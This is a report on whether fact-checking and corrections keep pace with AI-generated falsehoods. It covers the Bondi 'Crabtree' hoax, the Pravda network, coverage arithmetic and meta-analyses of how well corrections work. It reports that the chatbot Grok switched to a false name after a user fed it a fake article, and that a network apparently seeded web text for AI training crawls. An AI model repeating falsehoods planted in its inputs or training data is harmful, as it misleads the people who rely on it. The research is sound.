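# Can fact-checking and corrections keep pace with AI-amplified falsehoods?

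## What it means for corrections to keep pace

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against evidence and publishing a verdict. The published verdict and its evidence form a fact-check, which is one kind of correction. A correction is any message telling people that a claim they have encountered, or may encounter, is false. Newsrooms and specialist organisations write fact-checks, and several social media platforms now let ordinary users write corrections too.

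Generative AI systems, which create text, images, audio and video on request, make false material easy to produce. AI assistants (chatbots and search summaries that answer questions in their own words) also sometimes give false answers. But generative AI can also help people find false claims, check them and write corrections. Whether corrections keep pace depends on what happens between the time a falsehood appears and the time someone who believed it stops believing it.

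### One claim, from first post to correction

On Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. At about 6.45pm a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Footage was circulating on the social network X an hour later, according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*. That evening a website calling itself The Daily credited the act to "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional who did not exist, and included quotes supposedly from his hospital bed. A reporter for the Australian news site Crikey established in Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) that the article was on X by 9.46pm.

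Someone has to notice a falsehood before anyone can correct it, and here that happened quickly. According to Indicator, by about 11pm a television network had named al-Ahmed and expert sources had called The Daily a fake. At 12.20am Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, laid out the fabrication on X, two and a half hours after the article first appeared there.

Fact-checkers then had to choose the Crabtree story over other claims. AFR's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) lists what else was circulating that night: rumours of further attacks in nearby suburbs, a story that one gunman was a former Israeli soldier, and photographs of an innocent man who shared a gunman's name. Checking one claim leaves less time for the others, and a claim that nobody picks never gets corrected. The Crabtree story was prominent enough that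 several organisations took it up, including Full Fact in Britain, which published *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*.

This claim was easier to check than most because so much of the evidence against it was public. *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* (Schenk, 2025) reports that somebody registered the site's domain name anonymously on the day of the attack. In the article, the hero set out for a walk on Saturday afternoon, a day before the shooting. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* recounts how a Belgian broadcaster's fact-checker noticed that the photograph of the supposed crime reporter changed each time the page reloaded.

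Schenk logged an update to the fact-check at 9.11am on Monday, Sydney time, so it was published within eleven and a half hours of the first known post on X. In the meantime, Grok, a chatbot that X users can summon by tagging it in a post, first named Crabtree as the hero at 12.25am, five minutes after Ruser's debunking. Some of its later replies called the story fake news, but at 4am it was still giving some users the false name.

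Next, the people who had seen the falsehood had to see the correction. One X post naming Crabtree drew more than 122.5 million views, according to The Journal's *Conspiracies, false identities, and AI feature in misinformation shared after Sydney shooting*. That count comes from a single outlet, and it includes repeat views, so fewer people saw the post. Someone who scrolled past it on Sunday night had no particular reason to open a fact-checking website on Monday. A correction on the post itself would have reached people who saw it later. Volunteers wrote 358 notes on the subject over three days, but X shows a note to everyone only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful.

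Finally, the reader had to believe the correction. Some did not want to. One user replied to a viral post about al-Ahmed by insisting the man's name was Crabtree, then tagged Grok to confirm it. Even people who accept a correction often keep relying on the falsehood in their reasoning, which researchers call the continued influence effect.

A falsehood keeps spreading while people notice it, check it and publish a correction. Some people who see a falsehood get little or no benefit from fact-checking, because nobody chose to check it, the correction never reached them, or it reached them but had little effect.

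### Three ways AI adds falsehood

First, people use AI to make false content. Crikey ran the Crabtree article through two AI text detectors, and both rated it likely machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, so this is only a strong hint. The reporter then showed more clearly how easy the method has become by taking five minutes to set up a commercial chatbot that picked a news event, invented a contrary account and generated a whole news website around it. Ruser complained to the AFR that making fake information is "categorically easier" than waiting for reliable sources to report.

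People who make fakes want an audience, so fakes normally end up in public posts, where corrections can be attached. But each copy is a new post that needs its own correction. In October 2026, videos smeared two Democratic candidates for the US Senate, and a forensics expert judged both likely to be AI-generated or AI-altered. X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). A copy can also add a falsehood that the original post did not contain. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a video of the philanthropist dancing went up on Instagram with AI disclaimers on 16 October 2026, and that twelve days later an X account posted it with the words "this isn't AI".

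AI assistants also state falsehoods in their own answers. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that Grok correctly gave one user al-Ahmed's name, then switched to Crabtree after a second user gave it the text of the fake article. Grok's replies on X are public, so other users can correct them. AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that when one reply cast doubt on the real footage from the beach, users attached a note calling the reply misleading. Most conversations with assistants are private, however, so fact-checkers can't see a false answer and no one can attach a note to it. The user finds out only by doubting the answer and looking elsewhere.

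Automated accounts and sites repeat claims in bulk, so a claim can come back long after checkers have dealt with it. In November 2026, Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) described a network of more than 750 Facebook pages that spammed the platform with AI-generated stories. On 3 November 2026, an X post presented a video as showing an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier that day. Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) explains that the clip was AI-generated and months old, and that Lead Stories had already debunked another claim based on it. Whether a person or a program reposts such a clip, someone or some software has to recognise the old claim in the new post, a task known as claim matching, and attach the verdict again.

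Repeated posts on a platform can therefore be corrected one by one, but a free-standing website can't. X users can add a note to a post that links to The Daily, but they can't add one to The Daily's own page, and an AI assistant that draws on that page can repeat its contents in private conversations.

Four kinds of response recur in the debate:

- In professional fact-checking, trained staff choose claims, investigate them and publish verdicts under their organisation's name.
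- Community notes are short sourced corrections that a platform's users write and rate; X's programme, Community Notes, has since July 2025 also admitted notes from AI note writers, automated accounts whose proposals human raters judge, as Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes.
- Chatbots can check a claim when a user asks about it, in public on X or in a private conversation.
- Controls at the source act before or at publication, for instance by making a system refuse a request, or by adding a label or watermark that shows how a piece of content was made.

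### Measuring what corrections achieve

A correction can keep some people from encountering a falsehood and change the minds of people who have already encountered it. These two effects need separate calculations.

For the first, the share of false spread that corrections prevent is roughly

**share prevented ≈ C × R × E**

where

- C, coverage, is the share of false posts that ever receive a visible correction;
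- R, remaining exposure, is the share of a false post's total spread that is still to come when the correction appears;
- E, the effect on spread, is the proportion by which the correction cuts that remaining spread.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 false posts, each of which would get 10,000 views without corrections, for a total of 10 million. Corrections appear on 200 of the posts (C = 0.2), arrive when 30% of the views are still to come (R = 0.3), and halve the views from then on (E = 0.5). The 200 corrected posts would have drawn 2 million views, of which 600,000 were still to come. The corrections prevent half of those, or 300,000, which is 3% of the 10 million and equals the product of C, R and E.

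The formula accounts for delay, the time between a falsehood and its correction, through R instead of a separate term, because the effect of a delay depends on how fast the post spreads. A ten-hour delay does almost no harm if the post circulates for months, but if the post gets most of its views in one evening, the correction comes too late for most viewers.

Because the three quantities are multiplied, the result can't exceed any one of them. On the invented platform, even if every false post were corrected and the corrections stopped all further spread, they would prevent only 30% of views, because the other 70% occur before the corrections appear. Raising E to its maximum would double the share prevented, while raising C to its maximum would multiply it by five.

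The formula is an approximation and can mislead in three ways. First, it assumes the corrected posts are typical. If checkers concentrate on the most viral posts, a low C understates what they achieve, and weighting coverage by views would be fairer. Second, it ignores side effects, such as an author deleting a post after a correction appears. Third, R refers to the spread a post would have had without the correction, which nobody observes directly. In the example, each corrected post ends up with 8,500 views, 1,500 of them after the correction. An analyst who used only those totals would estimate remaining exposure at about 18% instead of 30%.

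The second sum concerns people who have already seen the falsehood:

**belief repaired ≈ reach of the correction × lasting effect on belief**

Reach is the share of people exposed to a falsehood who later see its correction. The lasting effect is the proportional drop in belief among those people that remains after the correction's initial effect fades. Suppose 200,000 people believe a false story, reach is 10%, and the lasting effect is 40%. Then 8,000 people, or 4% of the believers, give up the story for good. This assumes that believers are as likely as anyone else to see the correction. If they follow different accounts and distrust fact-checkers, the true figure is lower.

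Private answers from AI assistants fit badly into the first sum because no visible correction can be attached to them. C is therefore zero, and so is the product, however good corrections are elsewhere. Only a more accurate assistant, or a user who checks the answer, can reduce the harm.

### Two senses of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean that corrections keep preventing the same share of the spread as the volume of falsehoods grows. It can also mean that the absolute number of misled people falls. Suppose that in a second year on the invented platform, the number of false posts doubles, views per post stay the same, and correctors double their output at the same speed and quality. Corrections would then keep pace in the first sense but not the second.

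| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Posts with a correction | 200 | 400 |
| Views if nobody intervened | 10 million | 20 million |
| Share of views prevented | 3% | 3% |
| Views prevented | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Views that still happen | 9.7 million | 19.4 million |

The correctors had to double their work to keep pace in the first sense, but they failed in the second because twice as many views of false posts got through. If the same fraction of views misleads somebody and corrections repair the same share of false beliefs, twice as many people end the year misled.

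Bringing the second year's views back down to 9.7 million would take a prevented share of 51.5%. That is out of reach on this platform without faster corrections, because the exposure remaining when a correction arrives caps the share at 30%. Even if the volume rose by only 10%, the prevented share would have to go from 3% to about 12% to hold views level. When corrections prevent only a small share of views, almost any growth in false material adds more views than they prevent.

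The steady share is the fair test of the correctors, because they do not control how much falsehood other people produce. The absolute number is the better test of harm. It can fall without any improvement in corrections if controls at the source or more accurate AI assistants reduce the volume of falsehoods.

Volume here means views, because a false story misleads people only if they read it. AI can multiply posts much more easily than views, since people have limited time to read. If a network publishes ten times as many false stories, those stories may mostly compete with one another for the same readers. If that is usually the case, the growth in the table is far too steep. But if easier production also lets fakes appear sooner, as the Crabtree article did, or suit their audience better, views will rise along with posts.

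## How much false content AI adds and how fast

Reports about AI and falsehood tend to lead with one large number, but what that number counts varies. Items produced are the published posts, pages, pictures and videos. Distinct claims are the separate false statements in those items, and a thousand pages may contain only one. Items seen are those that reach someone's screen, which platforms report as views. People persuaded are those who end up believing something false. AI most easily increases the number of items produced, which can rise sharply while the other three numbers barely change.

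### One network, millions of articles

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites in dozens of languages run by Tiger Web, a company in Crimea, publishes far more articles than distinct false claims. The usual figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, and spread 207 false claims, or about 17,400 articles per claim. For 2025, NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* gives 6.3 million articles and 115 claims, or about 54,800 articles per claim.

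Checking 207 claims a year means checking about four a week. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, says it published more than 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025 (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025), so a single organisation of that size could have answered every claim. It could not have dealt with the 3.6 million articles, because spending one minute on each would take one person 60,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work. Coverage could therefore be complete when measured by claims but close to zero when measured by articles, and only claim matching could close that gap.

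The figure of 3.6 million articles is somewhat doubtful, though. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) gave it as the total for 2024. Eight days earlier, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) had given the same number as a yearly rate. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours in early 2025, and scaled the average of 213.4 up to all the sites and a full year. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The sample missed the site for American readers, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The group thought its estimate was too low,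 and because output varies so much between sites, it could be far off.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted the articles directly by extracting records from the sites. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives a total of 3.7 million articles by April 2025, the earliest from the summer of 2023. On that count, output for 2024 alone was probably below 3.6 million, although the dataset omits some Ukrainian sites. *Link by link* (2025), by ISD, a research organisation that tracks extremism and influence operations, gives a total of 5.8 million by November 2025. If both counts cover the same sites, the network added 2.1 million articles in about seven months, a rate of 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard's figure of 6.3 million for 2025 alone is larger than ISD's total for the network's entire existence. NewsGuard counts 280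 sites and ISD 87, which may account for part of the gap. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of several million articles a year.

The network writes nothing of its own. It copies Russian state media and Telegram channels, and AI probably translates, adapts and distributes the copies. Its several million articles therefore contain a smaller number of separate falsehoods, and some are ordinary news. In a sample of 100 articles from the American site on 30 January 2025, the American Sunlight Project found 20 about an air accident in Washington the day before. Dividing the total number of articles by the number of false claims therefore overstates how many times each claim was copied. The counts of 207 and 115 false claims may themselves be too low, because they include only the claims that NewsGuard's analysts identified.

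Few people read the sites. The web analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 unique visitors a month. Other sites spread some of the material further. ISD found 919 that linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025, and 81% of the 303 in English treated the article as a credible source. Those pages drew only about 22,000 engagements on four social networks. Nobody has measured how many people the network persuaded. Because the sites have no search function and scroll badly, the American Sunlight Project suspected that human readers were never the main audience and that the operators wanted the text to end up in AI models. By November 2025, Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers train on, contained about 40,000 of the network's English pages, up from 37 a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026).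 These counts don't measure how the pages affect AI assistants' answers.

Distinct false claims accumulate far more slowly than articles do. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reported that NewsGuard had debunked 400 false claims about the Russia-Ukraine war by late December 2025. Seven months later, the total was just over 450 (Roache, Tewa and colleagues, *Russia-Ukraine Disinformation Tracking Center*). That is about seven new claims a month, while a single network was probably publishing hundreds of thousands of articles a month. NewsGuard's count also depends on how many claims its staff can work through, so the true number of new claims is higher.

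### AI's share of what checkers find

Staff at the charity Full Fact suspected AI in four of the checks they published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, a comparison they described as anecdotal. The charity had predicted that AI would play a relatively small part in 2025, according to its review of that year. By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

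Full Fact published more than 643 fact-checks in 2025, about 54 a month, so the 27 counted in October 2025 would be half of an average month's work. That is well above the share of nearly a quarter, but the two figures probably have different definitions, since the monthly tally included any check where staff suspected AI. October 2025 may also have been unusual. Full Fact's numbers support a sharp rise between 2024 and 2026, but little more detail than that.

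ImageWhisperer, a website that analyses fact-checks from organisations around the world, has a wider sample. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 3,876 claims from 1 January to 1 June 2026, of which 1,229 (32%) involved AI. The share was 31% in an edition compiled six weeks earlier, so it held steady through the spring.

The best evidence for X is older. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected every post that had received a Community Note with helpful status (the rating that makes a note visible to all users) between January 2023 and January 2025. They had a language model, Gemma 3, read the 94,343 notes and mark those that described the post's content as AI-generated. Of the 82,076 posts, 6,024 (7.3%) had such a note. Human coders shown pairs of posts agreed well with the model. The method misses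 AI-made posts whose note writers did not notice or mention the AI, and those whose notes never gained helpful status.

| Sample | Period | Items | Involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with helpful notes (Drolsbach and colleagues) | January 2023 to January 2025 | 82,076 | 7.3% |
| Fact-checks worldwide (ImageWhisperer) | January to June 2026 | 3,876 | 32% |
| Full Fact's checks | Reported October 2026 | Not stated | Nearly a quarter |

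The difference between 7% and 32% doesn't show growth, because X users and professional checkers choose different things to correct. Growth did occur within single sources. An earlier study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), also used crowd annotations and recorded a spike in March 2023, after the image generator Midjourney released a new version. Most of that material was not political.

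NewsGuard's count of AI-written news sites rose from 49 in April 2023 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *The rise of AI-generated news websites*) to 3,006 in 16 languages by March 2026 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). Analysts found the first 49 by searching for stock phrases that chatbots produce. To be listed, a site must have a substantial portion of AI-made content, little human oversight, the look of an ordinary news outlet and no clear disclosure that it uses AI. Detection software proposes candidates, and analysts remove the mistakes. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* puts the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month.

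*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. That is five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages, so such counts depend heavily on who is looking and how. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found. Many of the articles translate or paraphrase the work of real journalists, so they are plagiarized but often not false. A count of sites therefore measures how much unsupervised text is being published, only some of which is false.

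### How generation changes a checker's work

Before generative AI, someone who wanted a fake photograph had to find a suitable old one or edit one by hand, and often left a trace that a checker could follow. Some AI fakes still leave one. During the Iran war of March 2026, a picture circulated of a missile with the Farsi inscription "in memory of the victims of Epstein Island". NewsGuard's analysts used a reverse image search to find an earlier version with no writing on the missile, and could show that somebody had added the words with an AI tool.

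A fully generated video has no earlier version to find, so checkers look for visual glitches and run detection software, which returns a probability. When NewsGuard tested a video of a supposed new charging port for the iPhone, one detector gave a 100% chance that it was AI-generated and another gave 76.4%. Most viewers don't have such software, and in a YouGov poll from March 2026 that Full Fact (2026) commissioned, only 3% of British adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. The poll measured confidence, not skill, but people who doubt their own judgment depend more on other people's.

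AI also produces many variants of the same kind of false story. Full Fact investigated a series of Facebook posts that paired AI pictures of British politicians with invented, heart-warming stories about them, including one about kindness to animals. Disproving one post does nothing about the next, which credits a different politician with a different good deed. Action against the publishers did help. After the investigation, Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed some of the most prolific accounts.

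The same item can also be used to support several claims, as the aircraft-carrier video was. An AI-generated clip of a mushroom cloud had been circulating since 2025 when people presented it in October 2026 as proof of Ukrainian military losses, according to Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026). Its history made it easier to check, because an AI clip that someone has already identified is as easy to trace as an old photograph.

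Translation also puts fact-checkers at a disadvantage. The Pravda network's French material goes to readers in France, Senegal and Burkina Faso, and its operators need no translators. A fact-check in English does little for a reader in Dakar unless somebody translates it.

Speed matters most in breaking news. After the attacks on Riyadh airport in autumn 2026, people shared two kinds of false footage, AI-generated clips and an old video of Dubai airport, according to Full Fact. The Dubai video is a traditional kind of fake, and a checker can disprove it conclusively by finding the original upload. The AI clips take longer to disprove. They are also easier to fit to the event, because their maker can describe the scene people expect instead of searching for similar footage.

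In the first hours after an attack, many people want pictures and few real ones exist, so either kind of fake can find an audience. The Crabtree article took about three hours to reach X, and an automated site like the one Crikey's reporter built could be faster. DFRLab found that the automated Pravda network's French output also surged around news events, such as the arrest of Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024.

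Some AI-generated pictures depict real events. One that circulated showed the cabin window that a passenger had nearly gone out through on a Ryanair flight. When Full Fact tested chatbots on the picture, most called it real. A fact-checker has to explain that the picture is fake but the accident happened, which is harder to fit into a headline.

### Whether more supply means more harm

Misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were overblown. They reasoned that there were already far more false stories than anyone could read, and that a small group of people who seek them out do most of the reading, so adding more changes little. They also pointed out that people could already make convincing fakes with ordinary tools, and that crude fakes already did well enough. They doubted that messages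 tailored to individuals persuade much better than general ones. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review similarly argues that people share things because they are funny or enraging, whatever technology made them.

Much of the evidence since then fits this. The Pravda network is close to a pure test of supply without demand, and its sites attracted almost no visitors. NewsGuard's *Reports* describes 73 TikTok accounts that made thousands of AI fakes about the British prime minister in 2025 and earned millions of views, or perhaps a few thousand per video. Simple fakes also remain common. Two thirds of the claims in ImageWhisperer's 2026 sample involved no AI. After the American capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a picture said to show him with a bag over his head was a 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein.

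How many people see a false claim may depend more on who posts it than on how it was made. In 2025, NewsGuard counted 825.2 million views on 28 false claims by Elon Musk, who owns X, or about 29 million views each. A Russian campaign of AI-fabricated scandals about France drew 55 million views in total that year.

But 55 million views is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra false content goes unread. NewsGuard attributes many such campaigns to an operation called Storm-1516, which typically starts with a fake news article and spreads it through a network of X accounts, often reaching tens of millions of views. Maitland and Lee found that in 2025 influence operations overtook official Russian state media as the largest source of false claims about the war. AI makes the articles cheaper to produce, but the operators still need accounts to spread them, so Storm-1516 is evidence for the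 combined effect of AI and these accounts, not of AI alone.

Drolsbach and colleagues challenge the sceptics more directly. In their data, AI-made posts were significantly more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, even though they tended to come from smaller accounts. If this is because their pictures are more striking, then AI is adding something that readers want. Other findings in the study support the sceptics, since the AI-made posts were more often entertainment and scored lower on believability and potential harm. However, a language model assigned those scores, and the data end in January 2025, before the rise that Full Fact's staff describe.

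The dispute is mainly about what AI-made falsehoods replace. A fake AI video raises the total number of false views if someone watches it instead of something true or harmless, but not if it replaces an older kind of hoax. None of these studies observed what people would have watched otherwise. People's limited attention also offers little protection during breaking news, when demand for pictures exceeds the supply of real ones, and it does not apply to the software that collects web pages for AI models.

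On balance, the sceptics seem right about bulk publishing, which has added millions of articles but attracted few readers. Their case looks weaker for material that appears early in a news event or that an existing network can spread. Neither side can say much about persuasion. The trade site DIGIT reported that the Alan Turing Institute had found limited evidence of AI changing who won elections, which is reassuring, but only about election results. The institute's researchers also found voters mistaking genuine political content for AI-made material, a harm that counting false items would miss.

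### What nobody can count

All the shares above have the same weakness, which is that nobody knows how many false items exist. Fact-checkers choose from what readers send them and what their monitoring tools find, and they mostly don't see private messages or conversations with AI assistants. 404 Media's *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector* raised this objection to a study of fact-checked images: a database of checks will miss most of the AI-made material, because making a fake takes much less effort than checking it.

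The size of the error depends on how fact-checkers choose what to check. Suppose 25 of every 100 items an organisation checks are AI-made, which is roughly Full Fact's position. If it checks AI-made falsehoods at half the rate of others, because there are too many of them, the pool it draws from contains 50 AI-made falsehoods for every 75 ordinary ones, and the true share is 40%. If it checks them at twice the rate, because they are striking and make good articles, the true share is 14%. Nobody has measured the two rates, so the true share can't be worked out from the published figure.

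O'Leary reports in Full Fact's October article that the charity and the University of Westminster studied 112 AI-made or AI-altered items with tens of millions of views between them. That averages hundreds of thousands of views each, but fact-checkers favour items that are already spreading, so a typical AI fake surely gets far fewer.

Trends in detected deepfakes can mislead if the search effort changes. The detection company IdentifAI identified four deepfake incidents in January 2020 and 3,165 in March 2026, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Deepfakes have plainly multiplied, but IdentifAI sells tools for finding them, and it will find more as those tools improve.

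Researchers can calculate coverage only within a set of content that someone has listed in full, such as the posts on X for which at least one user has proposed a note. No such list exists for the internet as a whole, so nobody can calculate coverage for it.

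## What a correction changes in people's beliefs

A correction may change someone's mind permanently, for a week, or only in part. In nearly all of the many experiments that have tested this, people read the correction because a researcher showed it to them. The results therefore show how a correction affects the beliefs of people who see it, but not how many people would see it outside the experiment.

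### How large the effect is

Most of the experiments share the design used in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, which describes trials from June and July 2021. Some participants only answered questions about a claim, others saw false information first, and others saw the false information followed by a correction. Comparing the groups shows how much the falsehood increased belief in the claim and how much of that increase the correction removed.

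Researchers use different rating scales, so they convert their results to a standardised effect size, d. This is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If uncorrected people rate a false claim at 4.5 out of 7 on average, corrected people rate it at 4.05, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.45 divided by 1.5, or 0.3. The average corrected person would believe the claim less strongly than about 62% of uncorrected people, compared with 50% if the correction did nothing. A meta-analysis combines effect sizes from many studies into one weighted average.

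Pooled estimates vary widely. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people and found that corrections had a very large effect, between 1.14 and 1.33. *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) found an average effect of only 0.29 on political claims, across 30 studies and 20,963 people. On the first estimate, roughly 90% of uncorrected people believe the falsehood more strongly than the average corrected person does, compared with 61% on the second.

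The type of falsehood probably explains much of this gap. In the studies that Chan and colleagues pooled, presenting the false information had a very large effect, between 2.41 and 3.08. That happens when participants have no opinion beforehand, for instance because the researchers invented the event, so the belief is only minutes old when it is corrected. A political claim often fits opinions that people have held for years, and Walter and colleagues found that existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge substantially weakened the effect of fact-checks. The effect was also smaller when the fact-check refuted only part of a claim or used a "truth scale", a graded rating from true to false.

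In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested whether results from rich countries held elsewhere. They ran simultaneous experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, testing two of the fact-checks in all four countries. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, about 15% of its range. The effect varied little between countries.

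Seeing the false claim, by contrast, had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. The fact-checks reduced belief by at least eight times as much as one exposure had raised it, so most of the belief they removed predated the exposure. Some participants had probably heard the claim before, and others may have guessed it was true because it sounded plausible. A correction can therefore help people who have never seen the falsehood, including those who will see it later.

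Corrections change people's feelings much less than their beliefs. During the 2020 US election, Coppock and colleagues tested fact-checks in eight experiments with 17,629 people and also asked how warmly participants felt towards the people and institutions in the claims. According to *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, fact-checks moved those feelings by 0.80 of a point and beliefs by about thirteen times as much. A voter may accept that a story about a candidate is false and still dislike the candidate about as much as before.

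### The backfire effect

Experiments in four countries found no sign of the backfire effect, the supposed tendency of people to believe a falsehood more strongly after someone corrects it, especially when the correction offends their politics. Many researchers had believed in the effect for some years. In IET's *Fact-checking shown to be highly effective in four-country study*, Wood recalled that when the team began working on misinformation about five years earlier, the consensus was that corrections were "aggravating the problem". A later experiment with Chinese university students, *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, also found no backfire effect, although some students kept relying on the falsehood.

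Some people may react badly to a particular correction, but on average corrections consistently make beliefs more accurate. Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to hold back for fear of strengthening a false belief.

There is better evidence for a different side effect, a loss of belief in true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in which 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw realistic social media posts containing one of several kinds of intervention, then rated true and false claims. The interventions lowered belief in both. A constant stream of warnings could therefore help people reject false claims while also making them doubt true ones.

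### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, such as those on vaccines or climate change. They concluded that these corrections were, on average, not successful. They first estimated the average effect at 0.19, then revised it to 0.11 after finding errors in their coding. The revised estimate is based on 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not rule out that corrections have no effect on average.

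However, this 0.11 measures something different from the d of 0.29 for political fact-checks. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, set out how they built it from two other measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Estimate (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | People who saw the falsehood and the correction, against people who saw only the falsehood | 0.39 (Chan and Albarracín) |
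| Persistence effect | People who saw both, against people who saw neither | 0.39 (Simmons) |
| Debunking effect | The two effects averaged together, with persistence counted as negative | 0.11 (Chan and Albarracín) |

Suppose, for illustration, that people who have never seen a false claim rate its truth at 30 out of 100, people who see it rate it at 70, and people who see it and then a correction rate it at 46. The correction has removed 24 of the 40 points that the falsehood added, and 16 remain. Counting the 16 as negative and averaging gives (24 − 16) / 2 = 4, which looks like almost no effect, although the correction removed 60% of the added belief. In general, if the falsehood adds M points and the correction removes a share c of them, the average is (2c − 1) × M / 2, which is zero when c is one half. A debunking effect near zero therefore means that corrections remove about half of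 the added belief.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made this objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (October 2025). They attributed the meta-analysis's null result to the "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". They were also concerned that, by their count, 35% of the papers they reviewed had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections of science misinformation do little or nothing.

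Chan and Albarracín replied that they had never said corrections had no effect, and pointed to the correction effect of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They defended the pooling by arguing that debunking a claim means getting rid of a misconception, not merely weakening it, so a fair measure has to count what is left over. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both correction and persistence, and using either one alone would have meant discarding many studies. They also argued that pooling helped offset publication bias, the tendency of weak results to go unpublished. Unsuccessful corrections seemed to be missing from the research on correction, and cases of weak persistence from the research on persistence, but these gaps largely balanced out when the two sets were combined. They also checked the 52 citing papers and found that only six made the mistaken claim.

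The publication bias suggests that the true correction effect is somewhat below 0.39. The way they dealt with it is less convincing, because two opposite biases can cancel out in an average without making that average a good answer to either question. The dispute is about whether "success" means reducing a false belief or removing it, not about the arithmetic. Hu, Lu and Yang reran the original code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* and got the same main results. Someone deciding whether to publish a correction needs to compare it with doing nothing. The correction effect measures that difference and is clearly above zero.

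The behavioural scientist Joe Simmons had raised the same problem four months before Butler and colleagues, in *Meaningless Means #4* on the blog Data Colada (Simmons, 2025). He compared the method to judging a diet. If someone hoping to lose ten pounds loses five, nobody averages the five lost with the five not lost and concludes that the diet failed. Simmons analysed the two kinds of effect separately, with a slightly different statistical model, and got 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence.

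Simmons then warned readers not to cite those numbers either. The studies tested different claims with different corrections on different people, and some were poorly done, so even an average of the correction effects alone doesn't describe the effect of any particular correction. This objection applies equally to the estimates of 0.29 and 1.14. It is a good reason to distrust their exact values and to prefer designs like Porter and Wood's, which test many fact-checks with the same procedure, but it gives less reason to doubt the direction of the effect, on which the analyses agree.

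Dividing the debunking effect by the sum of the debunking and persistence effects gives a rough estimate of the share of a false belief that a correction removes. Simmons's figures give 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.39), or 55%. The ranges that Chan and colleagues found in 2017, with persistence between 0.75 and 1.06, give 52% to 64%. Dividing their debunking effect by the full effect of the false information instead gives 37% to 55%. Because different studies supplied the different parts of these fractions, the evidence supports no estimate more precise than "about half, at first."

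### The influence that survives

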